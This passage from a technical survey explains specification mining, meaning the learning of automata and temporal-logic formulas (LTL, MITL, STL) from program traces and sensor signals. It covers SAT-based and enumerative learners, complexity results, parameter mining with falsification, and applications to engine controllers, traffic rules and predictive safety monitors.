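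5. Drop the rare edges. The tool removes edges that a run is unlikely to cross, then discards the weights. It can't rely on the raw counts, because an edge leading into a busy loop may have a count of 5 while the edges inside the loop have counts of 10,000, even though every run has to cross the first one. The tool therefore calculates the probability that a run crosses each edge.

For the socket example, the result is a small diagram of the correct order, with one loop for reading and writing and another for accepting new connections. A person can check the diagram by eye before giving it to a verifier.

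### Two bugs in sixteen programs

Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix computers. They chose a rule from the X11 manual about the "selection", the mechanism behind cut and paste. Under this rule, a program that claims the selection must pass on the timestamp of the event that triggered the claim.

The miner did not find the rule when it was trained on all the programs at once, because several of the programs broke it. The researchers then added the programs one at a time. The tool checked each new trace against the current specification, and an expert examined every trace that failed.

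| What happened | Programs |
|---|---|
| Provided the first specification, which the expert accepted | 1 |
| Passed the check | 4 |
| Failed because the specification was still too narrow | 6 |
| Broke the rule harmlessly | 3 |
| Broke the rule because of a bug | 2 |

The final automaton had six states and nine edges, and closely matched the manual's rule. The three harmless violations came from programs that used the selection for their own communication rather than for cut and paste, which showed that the manual had stated the rule too broadly.

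The result is useful, but the process relied heavily on the expert, who still had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces. The expert also had to remove the rare parts of the automaton by hand, since there was too little data for the tool to do so. In a later comparison, the tool and the expert disagreed about five of 27 states. Eleven of the 16 programs followed the rule, which fits the premise that correct behaviour is more common than incorrect behaviour, but the majority was too small for the miner to find the rule unaided.

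### Why no miner can always succeed

More data would not have removed the difficulty entirely. Ammons and colleagues consider several versions of the mining problem, adding assumptions each time, and explain why even the later ones remain too hard to solve.

In the most ambitious version of the problem, the miner receives unlabelled traces and must produce an automaton that generates exactly the correct ones. For some sets of correct traces, no such automaton exists. For example, a program might allocate any number of memory blocks and then free them all. A finite automaton cannot count without limit, so it cannot check that the two numbers match. But it can follow a single block, which the program allocates once and frees once. Ammons and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to scenarios with a small, fixed number of objects, and assume that a finite automaton can describe the correct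 scenarios.

The miner still cannot succeed because the training data may contain an unknown number of errors, so any collection of scenarios could be training data for any rule.

The next version removes the errors. The miner receives an endless sequence of correct scenarios that eventually includes every correct scenario, and it may revise its automaton after each one. It succeeds if the automaton eventually becomes right and never changes again. Although this test is generous, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no miner can pass it for every rule that a finite automaton can express.

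Suppose the scenarios so far show a program reading from a connection once, twice and three times before closing it. The rule could be "at most three reads" or "any number of reads". If the miner chooses "any number" and the true rule is "at most three", no later example will reveal the mistake, because every correct scenario also fits the broader rule. If it always chooses the narrowest rule and the true rule is "any number", each longer scenario only raises the limit, and the miner never reaches the true rule. It could switch to the broad rule after a while and return to the narrow one if no longer scenarios appear, but then someone could arrange the examples so that it switches back and forth forever.

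Gold's theorem does not rule out miners that have extra information or a smaller class of rules to choose from. Ammons and colleagues use frequencies as the extra information. In their last version of the problem, a weighted automaton produces the scenarios and gives correct ones a high probability. The miner must reliably approximate these probabilities in a reasonable time. Other researchers had already shown that this problem has no efficient solution in general. An efficient method exists for a class of automata without loops, but many interesting rules, including the one for sockets, need loops. Ammons and colleagues therefore used a method that has no guarantee but produced compact specifications in practice.

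A miner that relies on frequencies can't distinguish correct but unusual behaviour from a rare bug, so if it removes one, it will tend to remove the other. Removing correct behaviour can later cause false alarms.

### Learning a formula from labelled traces

Negative examples also provide extra information. If a trace with four reads is labelled unacceptable, the miner can reject "any number of reads". Much of the later research assumes both positive and negative examples are available, and looks for an LTL formula instead of an automaton.

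Neider and Roy define the task as finding the smallest formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. A formula's size is the number of different subformulas it contains, counting the formula itself. For example, G(r → F g) has size five because its subformulas are r, g, F g, r → F g and the whole formula.

The task would be trivial if the formula did not have to be small. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, one could describe the first step at which they differ, then join these descriptions with "and" and "or". The result would fit the examples perfectly but only memorise them. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, add that people find small formulas easier to understand.

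The runs labelled positive can be examples of failure. Neider and Gavran also studied a protocol that computers in a network use to elect a leader. The computers sometimes commit to different leaders, and Neider and Gavran labelled the runs where this happened as positive because they wanted a formula that described what went wrong.

### Requests and grants

The inferred rule depends heavily on the choice of traces, as a small example shows. Suppose a log covers three steps and records a request (r), a grant (g) or nothing (–) at each step. The intended rule is that every request is eventually followed by a grant, written G(r → F g).

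The miner starts with two positive traces, (r,–,g) and (–,r,g), and one negative trace, (r,–,–), where r is a request and g is a grant. The smallest formula consistent with all three is F g, "eventually g". This is the wrong rule, since it requires a grant even when nobody has asked for one.

Adding the quiet trace (–,–,–) as a positive example rules out F g. The miner could now return r → F g, which has size four but covers only a request at the very first step. To rule this out too, we add (–,r,–) as a negative example. The smallest formulas that fit all five traces have size five, and there are at least two of them:

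| Trace | Label | F g | G(r → F g) | F r → F g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (r,–,g) | positive | true | true | true |
| (–,r,g) | positive | true | true | true |
| (r,–,–) | negative | false | false | false |
| (–,–,–) | positive | false | true | true |
| (–,r,–) | negative | false | false | false |
| (r,g,r) | not in the sample | true | false | true |

G(r → F g) means that every r leads to g, while F r → F g means only that if r ever occurs, g occurs at some point. A single grant satisfies the second formula however many requests there are, even if it comes before them. The two formulas agree on all five examples, but (r,g,r) satisfies only the second, because its last request is never granted.

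Neider and Gavran's algorithm does not rank formulas of the same size, so it could return either. It can also list other formulas that fit. An engineer can then look for a trace that satisfies one formula but violates another, and decide whether that trace is acceptable. In this case, even the engineer may be unsure, because the recording could have stopped just before the second grant arrived.

### Searching by size

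Many earlier miners could only fill the gaps in a template such as G(? → X ?). Neider and Gavran found formulas of any shape by turning the search into a series of problems for a SAT solver. The solver checks whether any formula of size 1 fits the examples, then any formula of size 2, and so on.

To ask the question for size n, it numbers the subformulas of the unknown formula from 1 to n, where n is the whole formula. It then introduces true-or-false variables for three kinds of statement:

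- what a subformula is, for example "subformula 4 is an 'eventually'";
- what it applies to, for example "subformula 4 applies to subformula 2";
- when it is true, for example "subformula 4 is true at step 3 of trace 7".

Constraints relate these to one another. Each subformula has exactly one operator or proposition, and an operator can apply only to lower-numbered subformulas. A subformula's truth values must match its meaning, so if subformula 4 is "eventually subformula 2", it must be true at a step exactly when subformula 2 is true at that step or a later one. The whole formula must be true at the start of every positive trace and false at the start of every negative one.

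If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the algorithm constructs the formula from them. Otherwise, no formula of size n fits, and the algorithm tries n + 1. The first formula found is therefore a smallest one. With the five traces above, the solver would find no solution for sizes one to four and then return a formula of size five. The search always ends, because the formula that simply encodes the examples has finite size.

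The constraints grow with the number and length of the traces. Neider and Gavran tested 192 samples of 50 to 5,000 traces, and the algorithm often ran out of time on samples with more than about 2,000. They also tried a faster method, which learns small formulas from a few traces at a time and combines them in a decision tree. With the best settings, it finished every sample. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the first algorithm's, though about 70% were no larger.

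### Mislabelled traces

One wrong label can prevent an exact algorithm from finding the right rule. The algorithm then has to look for a more complicated formula that also fits the wrong label.

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) uses a MaxSAT solver instead, which must satisfy all the hard constraints and satisfies as many of the soft ones as it can. The constraints on the formula's structure and meaning are hard, and those requiring it to match the traces' labels are soft. The user sets an error limit, such as 5%, and the algorithm returns the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than that share of the traces.

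They tested both methods on 148 samples in which 5% of the data was noise. The exact algorithm ran out of time on 124 of them (84%). The MaxSAT version, with a limit of 5%, ran out of time on 87 (59%), and its formulas were about half as large.

An error limit can also allow a formula to misclassify the most important traces. If a sample has 99 positive traces and one negative, the formula "true", which accepts every trace, misclassifies only 1% of them. Gaglione and colleagues noticed the same problem with the labels reversed, and their decision-tree version gives the positive and negative examples equal total weight. Even so, the algorithm cannot distinguish a mislabelled trace from the only record of a rare and dangerous event.

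### How hard the search is

Fijalkow and Lagarde began the theoretical study of this problem in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), where they proved it NP-complete for several restricted versions of LTL. A computer can quickly check whether a given formula fits the examples, but no known method quickly finds a small one that fits in every case. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) extends the result to full LTL by showing that any SAT problem can be turned into a problem of learning a formula. Since each problem can be translated into the other, it is reasonable to use a SAT solver for the search.

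Accepting a formula somewhat larger than necessary may help, though the same approach does not help much for automata. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an automaton within any polynomial factor of the smallest size. For formulas with only "next" and "and", however, Fijalkow and Lagarde found an efficient algorithm that comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size. They also claimed that no efficient algorithm could do better, but *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023), a longer version of their work, corrects that claim.

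These results concern the worst case. Inferring rules from ordinary logs may be much easier, and most practical progress has come from exploiting this.

### When there are only positive examples

Negative examples are often unavailable. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) points out that collecting them from a self-driving car or a medical device could mean hitting pedestrians or injuring patients. But with only positive examples, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which every trace satisfies.

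One remedy is to ask for a more specific formula, meaning one that allows fewer traces, while limiting its size. Without the limit, the most specific formula would allow only the traces in the sample, which amounts to memorising them. Roy and colleagues combine the two requirements, as Avellaneda and Petrenko had done for automata in 2018. Their algorithm looks for a formula that fits the examples and stays within the limit, where no other such formula is more specific. One version starts with a formula that fits, generates an artificial negative example to push the search towards a more specific one, and repeats this until no more specific formula is left. Another version, which does part of this with logical constraints, was about three times as fast on average.

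The size limit strongly affects the result. For the two positive traces from before alone, (r,–,g) and (–,r,g), both F r and F g qualify with a limit of two, because they fit and neither implies the other. With a limit of three, F g no longer qualifies, because X X g, "there is a grant at the third step", also fits both traces and is more specific. Yet the timing of the grants may be a coincidence. Too high a limit leads to rules based on such coincidences, though real rules are missed if the limit is too low.

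Gold's theorem still applies. The formula concisely describes the examples, but the true rule may be broader or narrower.

### Faster miners

The fastest recent tools no longer rely on general-purpose solvers. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a tool that builds formulas from the smallest upwards. For each formula, Bolt stores a row of bits recording whether the formula is true at each step of each trace, so applying the operator "next" only requires shifting the bits by one place. If two formulas have the same bits throughout the sample, Bolt keeps only one.

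Even so, the number of formulas grows exponentially with size, and the search can't go much beyond size eight. At that point, Bolt stops building new temporal formulas and uses "and" and "or" to combine the ones it has. Suppose φ₁ is true of one positive trace and no negative ones, while φ₂ and φ₃ are true of all the other positive traces, but each is also true of one negative trace, a different one in each case. Then φ₁ ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃) fits the whole sample. A combination that fits the sample exists whenever, for each pair of a positive and a negative trace, some stored formula is true of the positive one and false of the negative one. When searching for a small combination, Bolt keeps only the 100 most promising ones of each size.

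Bathie and colleagues compared it with Scarlet, previously the best tool for ordinary processors, which cannot reliably find formulas larger than size 15:

| | Scarlet | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved within 60 seconds, out of 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Average time for the tasks it solved | 4.21 s | 2.05 s |
| Average formula size, relative to the smallest found by any tool | 1.15 | 1.01 |

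Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formula was no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. The difference in average time is much smaller, partly because Bolt's average includes many hard tasks that Scarlet failed to solve. Where both could run, a program by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger that uses graphics processors solved 10,948 of 11,038 tasks, compared with 10,259 for Bolt, but it cannot handle traces of 64 steps or more.

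These are large gains, but they measure how quickly a tool finds a formula that fits. The researchers generated the traces from known formulas, with at most 64 steps per trace and 100 traces per label, and counted a task as solved when the tool returned any consistent formula. In the request-and-grant example, either of the two formulas of size five would have counted as a solution.

### Adding time limits and data

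Inferring a rule about timing requires the times of events as well as their order. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) gives the example of a scheduler that runs two tasks. The first task finishes 3.5 time units after it starts in a positive trace, but takes 12.5 units and misses its deadline in a negative one. The events come in the same order in both, so no LTL formula over these events can distinguish the traces.

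Their method looks for pairs of traces like these and finds a delay that is below some whole number in one trace and above it in the other. It then adds a new proposition to the traces, such as "the task finishes within 5 units", and passes them to Bolt, which treats the proposition as an ordinary event. Ho and colleagues prove that the method finds a formula whenever a timed automaton (an automaton with clocks) could separate the examples. But it cannot determine the deadline from these two traces, because any whole number from 4 to 12 would separate them. Choosing such numbers well becomes a central problem with continuous sensor signals.

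They also tested the method on a simulated controller for a railway crossing gate. They trained it on up to 100 positive and 100 negative traces, and the best formula classified 94.48% of 10,000 new traces correctly. Guessing would get about half right. The formulas for this controller had about 37 operators on average, so few engineers could check one by reading it. With 300 or more traces of each label, Bolt ran out of time unless the method first reduced the number of added propositions. The reduction let it handle up to 600, but made the formulas longer and less accurate.

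*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) extends rule mining to traces that contain data such as coordinates. The method first finds how the values change from step to step, for example that a move adds or subtracts one. It then mines temporal rules about these changes and comparisons between values.

They illustrate it with FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into any of three holes. From two successful and two failed games, the method correctly learned that the player must eventually reach the goal. It also learned that the player must never move upwards, a meaningless rule that happened to separate the successful games from the failed ones. When the researchers generated a player from these rules and let it play, it walked straight down into a hole.

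This added a negative example, and the next rule was to avoid two of the holes. The new player fell into the third, so the next rule was to avoid all three, and the player then won consistently. Because the rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, it also works on boards with a different layout. Across a set of similar games, players generated from the mined rules won every game on new boards after at most 20 examples.

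Each fall corrected the rule because it supplied the negative example that the sample lacked. Learning from failures does little harm in a game, but engineers can't let a car hit pedestrians so that it learns to avoid them. They would need to find the faulty rule in simulation, or have someone who knows the task notice a rule that makes no sense, such as "never move upwards" in the game.

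## Inferring limits and rules from sensor signals

Vehicles and many other machines produce measurements in metres and seconds, so a rule about their behaviour needs numbers as well as a logical form. In the simplest kind of mining, an engineer fixes the form by writing a template in signal temporal logic (STL), such as G(gap ≥ c), which means "always keep a gap of at least c metres". An algorithm then finds a value of c that fits the recordings.

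### Four drivers and one tailgater

Suppose an engineer records four drivers, whose smallest gaps to the car in front are 14, 17, 9 and 21 metres. A driver obeys the rule if c is no greater than that driver's smallest gap:

| Value of c | Drivers who obey G(gap ≥ c) |
|---|---|
| Up to 9 m | all four |
| Above 9 m, up to 14 m | three |
| Above 14 m, up to 17 m | two |
| Above 17 m, up to 21 m | one |
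| Above 21 m | none |

All four drivers obey "at least 9 metres". They also obey "at least 2 metres", but that rule would allow a car to drive much closer than any of them did. Miners therefore look for the tightest value, which lies on the boundary between the values that the data satisfy and those that they violate. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, point out that knowing a car never exceeds 200 mph is of little use, and that it is more useful to know the car can reach 100 mph but not 101. An algorithm that simply maximised robustness would choose the looser rule, because the tailgater satisfies "at least 9 metres" with a robustness of 0 and "at least 2 metres" with a robustness of 7.

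The tightest value depends only on the tailgater. If the other three drivers had stayed 50 metres back, it would still be 9 metres. More recordings can lower it but never raise it, because a new driver either keeps at least 9 metres or sets a new minimum. If the engineer lets one driver in four break the rule, the tightest value rises to 14 metres, but someone has to choose how many drivers may break it. The gaps alone also don't show whether the driver at 9 metres did anything wrong, since another car may have cut in.

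The better value also depends on how the engineer will use it. Leaving the tailgater out of an environment model E is risky, because a proof that assumes gaps of at least 14 metres does not cover a driver who was on the road that day. In a specification Φ for an automated car, 14 metres is more sensible, because the tailgater is a poor example to follow.

A different template can change who counts as the tailgater. Suppose the 9-metre gap occurred in a queue moving at 5 m/s, and the 21-metre gap on a fast road at 30 m/s. In the template G(gap ≥ c × speed), c is a time in seconds. At those moments, the driver in the queue was 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, and the driver on the fast road only 0.7 seconds. Searching for c within a template that omits speed cannot show the engineer that speed should have been included.

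### Monotone parameters and the boundary

When a simple rule has only one unknown number, anyone can read that number off the data. For longer formulas, the algorithm has to try values and check each one against the recordings. It can save a lot of work if the parameter is monotone, meaning that changing it in one direction always makes the formula easier to satisfy. The parameter c is monotone because lowering it can never make a driver who obeys the rule break it.

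The algorithm can then use binary search. If c lies between 0 and 50 metres, it first tries 25. At least one driver violates that value, so all higher values fail too. It next tries 12.5, which also fails, and then 6.25, which all four drivers satisfy. After six checks, it has narrowed the range to less than a metre.

Some parameters are not monotone. In "the speed always stays within 5 km/h of p", raising p can make the rule true for a fast driver but false for a slow one. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every template whether a parameter is monotone. In practice, they use an SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas containing arithmetic. It settled each of their four published examples in about a tenth of a second.

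When a template has two parameters, the boundary is usually a curve and there are many tightest answers. Jin and colleagues studied how quickly the ratio of air to fuel settles after a disturbance in a model of a petrol engine's fuel control. When they prioritised accuracy, the ratio settled to within 0.005 of its reference value after 1.41 seconds, and when they prioritised speed, the result was within 0.0075 after 1.24 seconds. Neither rule is tighter than the other, so the engineer has to decide whether accuracy or speed matters more.

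*Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes how to map the curve that separates the pairs of parameter values a recording passes from those it fails. The curve can be computed exactly, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the formula. It takes less computation to pick a pair of values and run a monitor on the recording. If both parameters are monotone, one check settles a whole rectangle of pairs, because when a pair passes, every easier pair also passes, and when it fails, every harder pair also fails. The algorithm repeats these checks until the undecided area is small enough.

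The survey also describes a method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues that uses the boundary to sort unlabelled recordings. It represents each recording by a point on its own boundary, then groups recordings whose points are close together. For the four drivers, these points are 9, 14, 17 and 21. With more drivers and a template that includes speed, the groups might correspond to driving styles. Each group gets its own formula, but a person would still have to decide which style is acceptable.

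### Proposing a rule and trying to break it

A fixed set of recordings may not contain the worst case. If engineers have a model of the system that they can simulate, they can look for the worst case deliberately. Jin and colleagues do this in a loop:

1. Simulate the system at least once and keep the trace.
2. Find the tightest parameter values that all the traces so far satisfy.
3. Search for an input that makes the model violate the resulting formula. The search tries many inputs and moves towards those with lower robustness. This is known as falsification.
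4. If the search finds a violation, add that trace to the collection and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and return the formula.

In ordinary verification, a counterexample means that the system is at fault, but in this loop it means that the proposed rule was too tight, so the loop relaxes the rule. The resulting rule describes what the model does, and an engineer has to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable.

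Their simplest test was a model of a car with a four-speed automatic gearbox. They first checked whether the car stayed below 120 mph and the engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute, and both exceeded those limits. The check didn't show by how much, so they used the loop to find limits that the car and engine stayed within, which were 155.5 mph and 4,857 revolutions per minute. This took 120 simulations when one number described the driver's input, and 2,362 when four numbers did.

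The loop can stop too early, since failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Jin and colleagues also asked how long the gearbox always stays in second gear after shifting into it. The answer depended heavily on how many starting points the search used:

| Starting points | Simulations | Shortest stay in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.14 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.06 s |

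With five starting points, the loop returned a rule that was wrong by a factor of about 18. Gears are hard for this kind of search because the gear number changes in jumps, so most small changes to the input leave the robustness unchanged and give the search no direction to follow. Even the last figure is only the shortest stay found so far, and a shorter one may exist.

### A bug in a diesel engine controller

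Their industrial case was an experimental controller for a diesel engine's air supply. Two of the researchers worked at Toyota's technical center. The model had more than 4,000 blocks, including lookup tables and switches, and took the fuel injection rate and engine speed as inputs. They studied the pressure in the intake manifold, through which air enters the engine.

The designers first wanted to know how far the pressure overshoots after a sudden change in fuel injection. The loop generated eight limits in turn. The falsifier found simulations that exceeded each of the first seven, but found none that exceeded the eighth. The process took 7,000 simulations over 13 hours.

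Next came the settling time. With x for the difference between the pressure and its reference value, the template was

G[τ,∞)(|x| < π),

which means that from time τ onwards the error stays below π. The designers wanted the shortest possible τ, as long as the error was within 10% of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, τ had moved almost to the end of the simulation and the error was still too large. The falsifier had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating and never settled.

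The designers had not expected the sustained oscillation and confirmed that it came from a real bug, an incorrect value in a lookup table. They corrected the value and simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. Jin and colleagues then mined the new version, which took about four hours for the overshoot and nine for the settling time, and the oscillation did not return. They did not publish the actual limits because they were proprietary.

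Looking for the bug directly would have been harder. A falsifier needs a precise formula, so an engineer would have had to guess the size, frequency and start time of an oscillation that nobody knew about. "The pressure settles" required no such guesses. But the loop only produced an unusually late settling time, and recognizing that as a fault depended on the designers' knowledge that the pressure in a working engine should settle sooner.

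For this reason, *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* treats formulas extracted from simulations as drafts, or "de facto" specifications of a design, which an engineer then refines into requirements for later versions. This works well for an engine, because its makers have a detailed model and know roughly how it should behave. It is much harder to apply to the four drivers, because engineers would need a simulator of human drivers to search for a worse tailgater, and the tailgaters it produced would only be as realistic as its model of people.

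### Learning the form as well as the numbers

If nobody knows which template to use, the miner has to find the formula's form too. Most methods for this need labelled recordings, such as drives marked safe or unsafe, and search for a formula that separates them by label.

A decision tree does this by asking a series of questions. The user supplies a list of simple templates, such as "always at least" and "eventually at most", and the algorithm picks the template and numbers that best split the recordings. It then splits each half again until the groups are pure enough. Suppose the first question is whether the gap always stays at 10 metres or more. Drives that pass count as safe. For the rest, the second question is whether the speed always stays at 5 m/s or less, and drives that pass this one also count as safe. The tree then translates into

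G(gap ≥ 10) ∨ G(speed ≤ 5).

This formula is easy to read but slightly wrong. A driver who crawls through a queue with an 8-metre gap and later drives fast with a 40-metre gap has done nothing unsafe, but the first action violates the gap half and the second violates the speed half. The formula should be G(gap ≥ 10 ∨ speed ≤ 5), with the "or" inside the "always". A tree built from these templates can't produce that, because it only combines complete temporal formulas. The tree can also grow very large and overfit the training data, so some versions prune it afterwards.

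Other methods search among whole formulas. One enumerates them from smallest to largest, as Bolt does for event logs, and fits the numbers in each. To avoid repeating work, it skips any new template whose robustness values on a sample of recordings match those of an earlier template.

In grammar-based search, the user writes a grammar that defines which formulas are allowed, and the algorithm changes candidate formulas at random. Genetic programming maintains a population of formulas, swaps parts between two of them or replaces a part with a new one, and keeps the formulas that score best. Simulated annealing works on a single formula and sometimes accepts a change that lowers its score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck at a formula that no small change can improve.

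Neural methods adjust the numbers in a formula by gradient descent, the technique used to train neural networks. Robustness is hard to optimize this way because it is computed from minimums and maximums, so a small change at most moments of a recording doesn't affect the score. Some methods therefore replace the minimums and maximums with smooth approximations. Bartocci and colleagues describe stlcg, a 2020 tool that computes robustness in the same kind of graph that machine learning software uses. It could learn thresholds but not time limits, and the user had to supply the template. More recent methods also learn the form of the formula. *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining*, by Fan and Kong, covers 14 papers published since 2020. Two of them use neural networks to learn formulas for classifying recordings, and one of those two combines the network with decision trees.

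| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Labelled recordings and a list of simple templates | A combination of those templates, sometimes very long |
| Enumeration by size | Labelled recordings, monotone parameters and an error limit | The smallest formula within the limit, if it finds one |
| Grammar-based search | A grammar and a way to score formulas | The best formula it happened to find |
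| Neural network | Labelled recordings and, usually, a smooth version of robustness | A formula whose numbers, and sometimes form, come from training |

All of these formulas describe one run at a time. Nesterini has also developed a method for mining hyperproperties, which are rules that compare several runs. For example, a hyperproperty might require a car to follow nearly the same path whenever it meets the same situation.

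### Rules from unlabelled traffic

Recordings of real traffic rarely come with labels, because someone would have to watch thousands of drives and judge each one. In *Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming*, Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi (2021) inferred traffic rules from unlabelled data, which recorded the positions and speeds of 5,678 vehicles over 19,679 video frames. They believed their study was the first of its kind on unlabelled real traffic.

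Their formulas refer to the past instead of the future, so a monitor can check them at any moment without waiting to see what happens next. One of their examples of what STL can express is a speed limit of 30 km/h that applies only when another car has come within 30 metres during the past minute. To keep the results readable, they limited the size of the formulas and how deeply temporal operators could be nested.

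Pigozzi and colleagues have no labels, so they judge a formula by its robustness. They look for formulas whose robustness is as close to zero as possible for all the vehicles, so that each vehicle only just satisfies or only just violates the rule. This excludes uninformative rules such as "always below 1,000 km/h", which every vehicle satisfies by a huge margin.

However, a rule that drivers narrowly break scores as well as one that they narrowly obey. Suppose a simplified version of this goal is applied to the four drivers. At c = 9, their smallest gaps differ from the threshold by 5, 8, 0 and 12 metres, or 25 in total. At any value from 14 to 17, the total is only 15. The algorithm would therefore choose a value in this range, and one or two of the four drivers would break the resulting rule. This value lies in the middle of the drivers' smallest gaps, so a single tailgater affects it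 less than it would affect the minimum, but it has no particular connection with safety.

Pigozzi and colleagues report that the mined formulas fit the data and that people can interpret them, and suggest using them to monitor traffic and plan safety measures. Fan and Kong add that such rules could guide automated driving. A description of normal traffic is useful for monitoring because it makes unusual vehicles easier to notice, but a car that followed it would copy common bad habits. In the German motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues studied, 37% of vehicles came too close to the car in front at some point, so a following distance mined from typical drivers there could easily be shorter than the safe one.

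### Monitors that predict a violation

A car's runtime monitor can only check what the car can measure. The rule "stay at least 5 metres from the car in front" refers to the true distance. A simulator can supply this distance exactly, but a car with a camera has to estimate it. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) mined formulas that predict from observable data whether the car is about to break such a rule.

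The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car uses a camera to follow another car, and a dark object at the roadside can mislead it into steering towards the object. A run is safe if the distance between the cars always stays between 5 and 15 metres. In the second, a car has to change lane before it hits the traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle, staying more than 0.75 metres from the cones' centre.

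For each task, the researchers simulated 2,000 runs for training and 400 for testing. About 15% of the runs were unsafe in the following task and about 5% in the cones task. The simulator used the true distances to label each run as safe or unsafe. The miner received only the observable data, with the last 100 simulation steps removed, so it had to find early signs of trouble. It used simulated annealing to learn ten short formulas, each from a different batch of 200 runs. To classify a new run, the monitor adds up the robustness of all ten formulas and raises an alarm if the total isn't positive. A formula violated by a wide margin therefore counts for more than one violated by a narrow margin.

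The next table compares this monitor with an earlier one that takes a majority vote among decision trees:

| Task | Monitor | Runs classified correctly | Alarms that were justified | Unsafe runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Mined formulas | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Following a car | Decision trees | 83% | no alarms | 0% |
| Traffic cones | Mined formulas | 93% | 81% | 96% |
| Traffic cones | Decision trees | 94% | 100% | 4% |

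Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The decision trees got 83% of the following runs right by calling all of them safe, and in the cones task they scored slightly higher than the mined formulas while missing nearly every unsafe run. Nesterini and colleagues avoid this by heavily penalising any formula that misclassifies more than 70% of either the safe or the unsafe runs. They suggest that the trees did badly because they are trained to minimise overall error, which is easy to keep low when unsafe runs are rare. The comparison may therefore reflect how each method handles unbalanced data more than any general advantage of formulas over trees. Even the mined monitor missed an average of 16 of the 69 unsafe following runs.

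The formulas are much shorter than the trees, which had up to 200 nodes, but training took longer. Learning ten formulas for the following task took about 16 hours, compared with one hour for the trees. The longer training slows only the preparation, since checking a short formula while driving is fast.

One of the mined formulas for the following task is

F[321,∞) G(black pixels < 37.6).

Nesterini and colleagues read it as a requirement that the number of black pixels in the camera image stays below 38 after step 321, which fits the idea that the car shouldn't get too close to a dark object. The formula is weaker than that, because "eventually always" is true of a finite recording whenever the condition holds at the last step. For any recording longer than 321 steps, the formula therefore checks only the image taken 100 steps before the end of the run. A mined formula for the cones task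 also reduces to a check of the last step. It requires the second-largest object the car's recogniser has detected to be big enough, probably because a car that has not yet recognised all the cones is in danger.

These checks work in the simulator, but counting black pixels is unlikely to work on a real street, which has shadows, tyres and wet asphalt. Nesterini and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic data from one field, though they expect the formulas to work despite noise.

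The method also starts from a rule that somebody has already written, so it can't supply a missing specification. The researchers chose the limits of 5, 15 and 0.75 metres, and the miner translated them into terms that the car can observe, which makes the specification usable on the road.

### What a controller needs from its surroundings

Mining can also help model a component's environment when engineers know what the component's output should look like but not which inputs it can handle. In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020) infer a condition on the inputs that guarantees the right output. In their simplest example, a component delays its input by one second, so if the output must be positive from second 1 to second 100, the input must be positive from second 0 to second 99.

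Fan and Kong's algorithm generates random inputs, runs the model on each and labels it good or bad according to the output. It then tries formulas of increasing length until one separates the good inputs from the bad with high accuracy. A falsifier then looks for an input that satisfies this formula but leads to a bad output. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it to the bad examples and continues the search. They report that this produced throttle conditions that keep an engine and vehicle from going too fast, and limits on the throttle angle that keep the air-fuel mixture efficient.

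An assumption can guarantee the requirement and still be useless, like the assumption that nobody steps onto the crossing. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, describe this as a trade-off between soundness and informativeness. A sound assumption guarantees the requirement, and an informative one allows as many inputs as possible. Their method lets the user prioritize either. It can also find conditions that combine several inputs arithmetically, such as a limit on the sum of two signals. They evaluated it on models from Lockheed Martin and on part of a satellite's control system.

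In *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues (2016) used requirement mining and model checking together on car software at Toyota. Model checking matters here because it covers every input the model allows, whereas a falsifier covers only the inputs it tries.

For the crossing, such a method could recover the two-cell assumption by simulating pedestrians who step out at different moments. The simulations would show that the vehicle fails only when someone steps out while it is less than two cells away, and the method would return the condition that nobody steps out that late. The engineers wouldn't have to think of the assumption themselves, but someone would still have to watch pedestrians to find out whether it is true.

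### Faults that experts recognise but cannot define

Experts can sometimes point to bad behaviour but can't express it as a formula, and a miner may not find a short one either. *Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis* (Bloem, Maderbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from electronics. After a disturbance, a voltage regulator's output should return to its target and stay there. Small oscillations may remain within every written limit but still shorten the circuit's life. Designers can often see which oscillations are harmful, but struggle to describe the difference mathematically.

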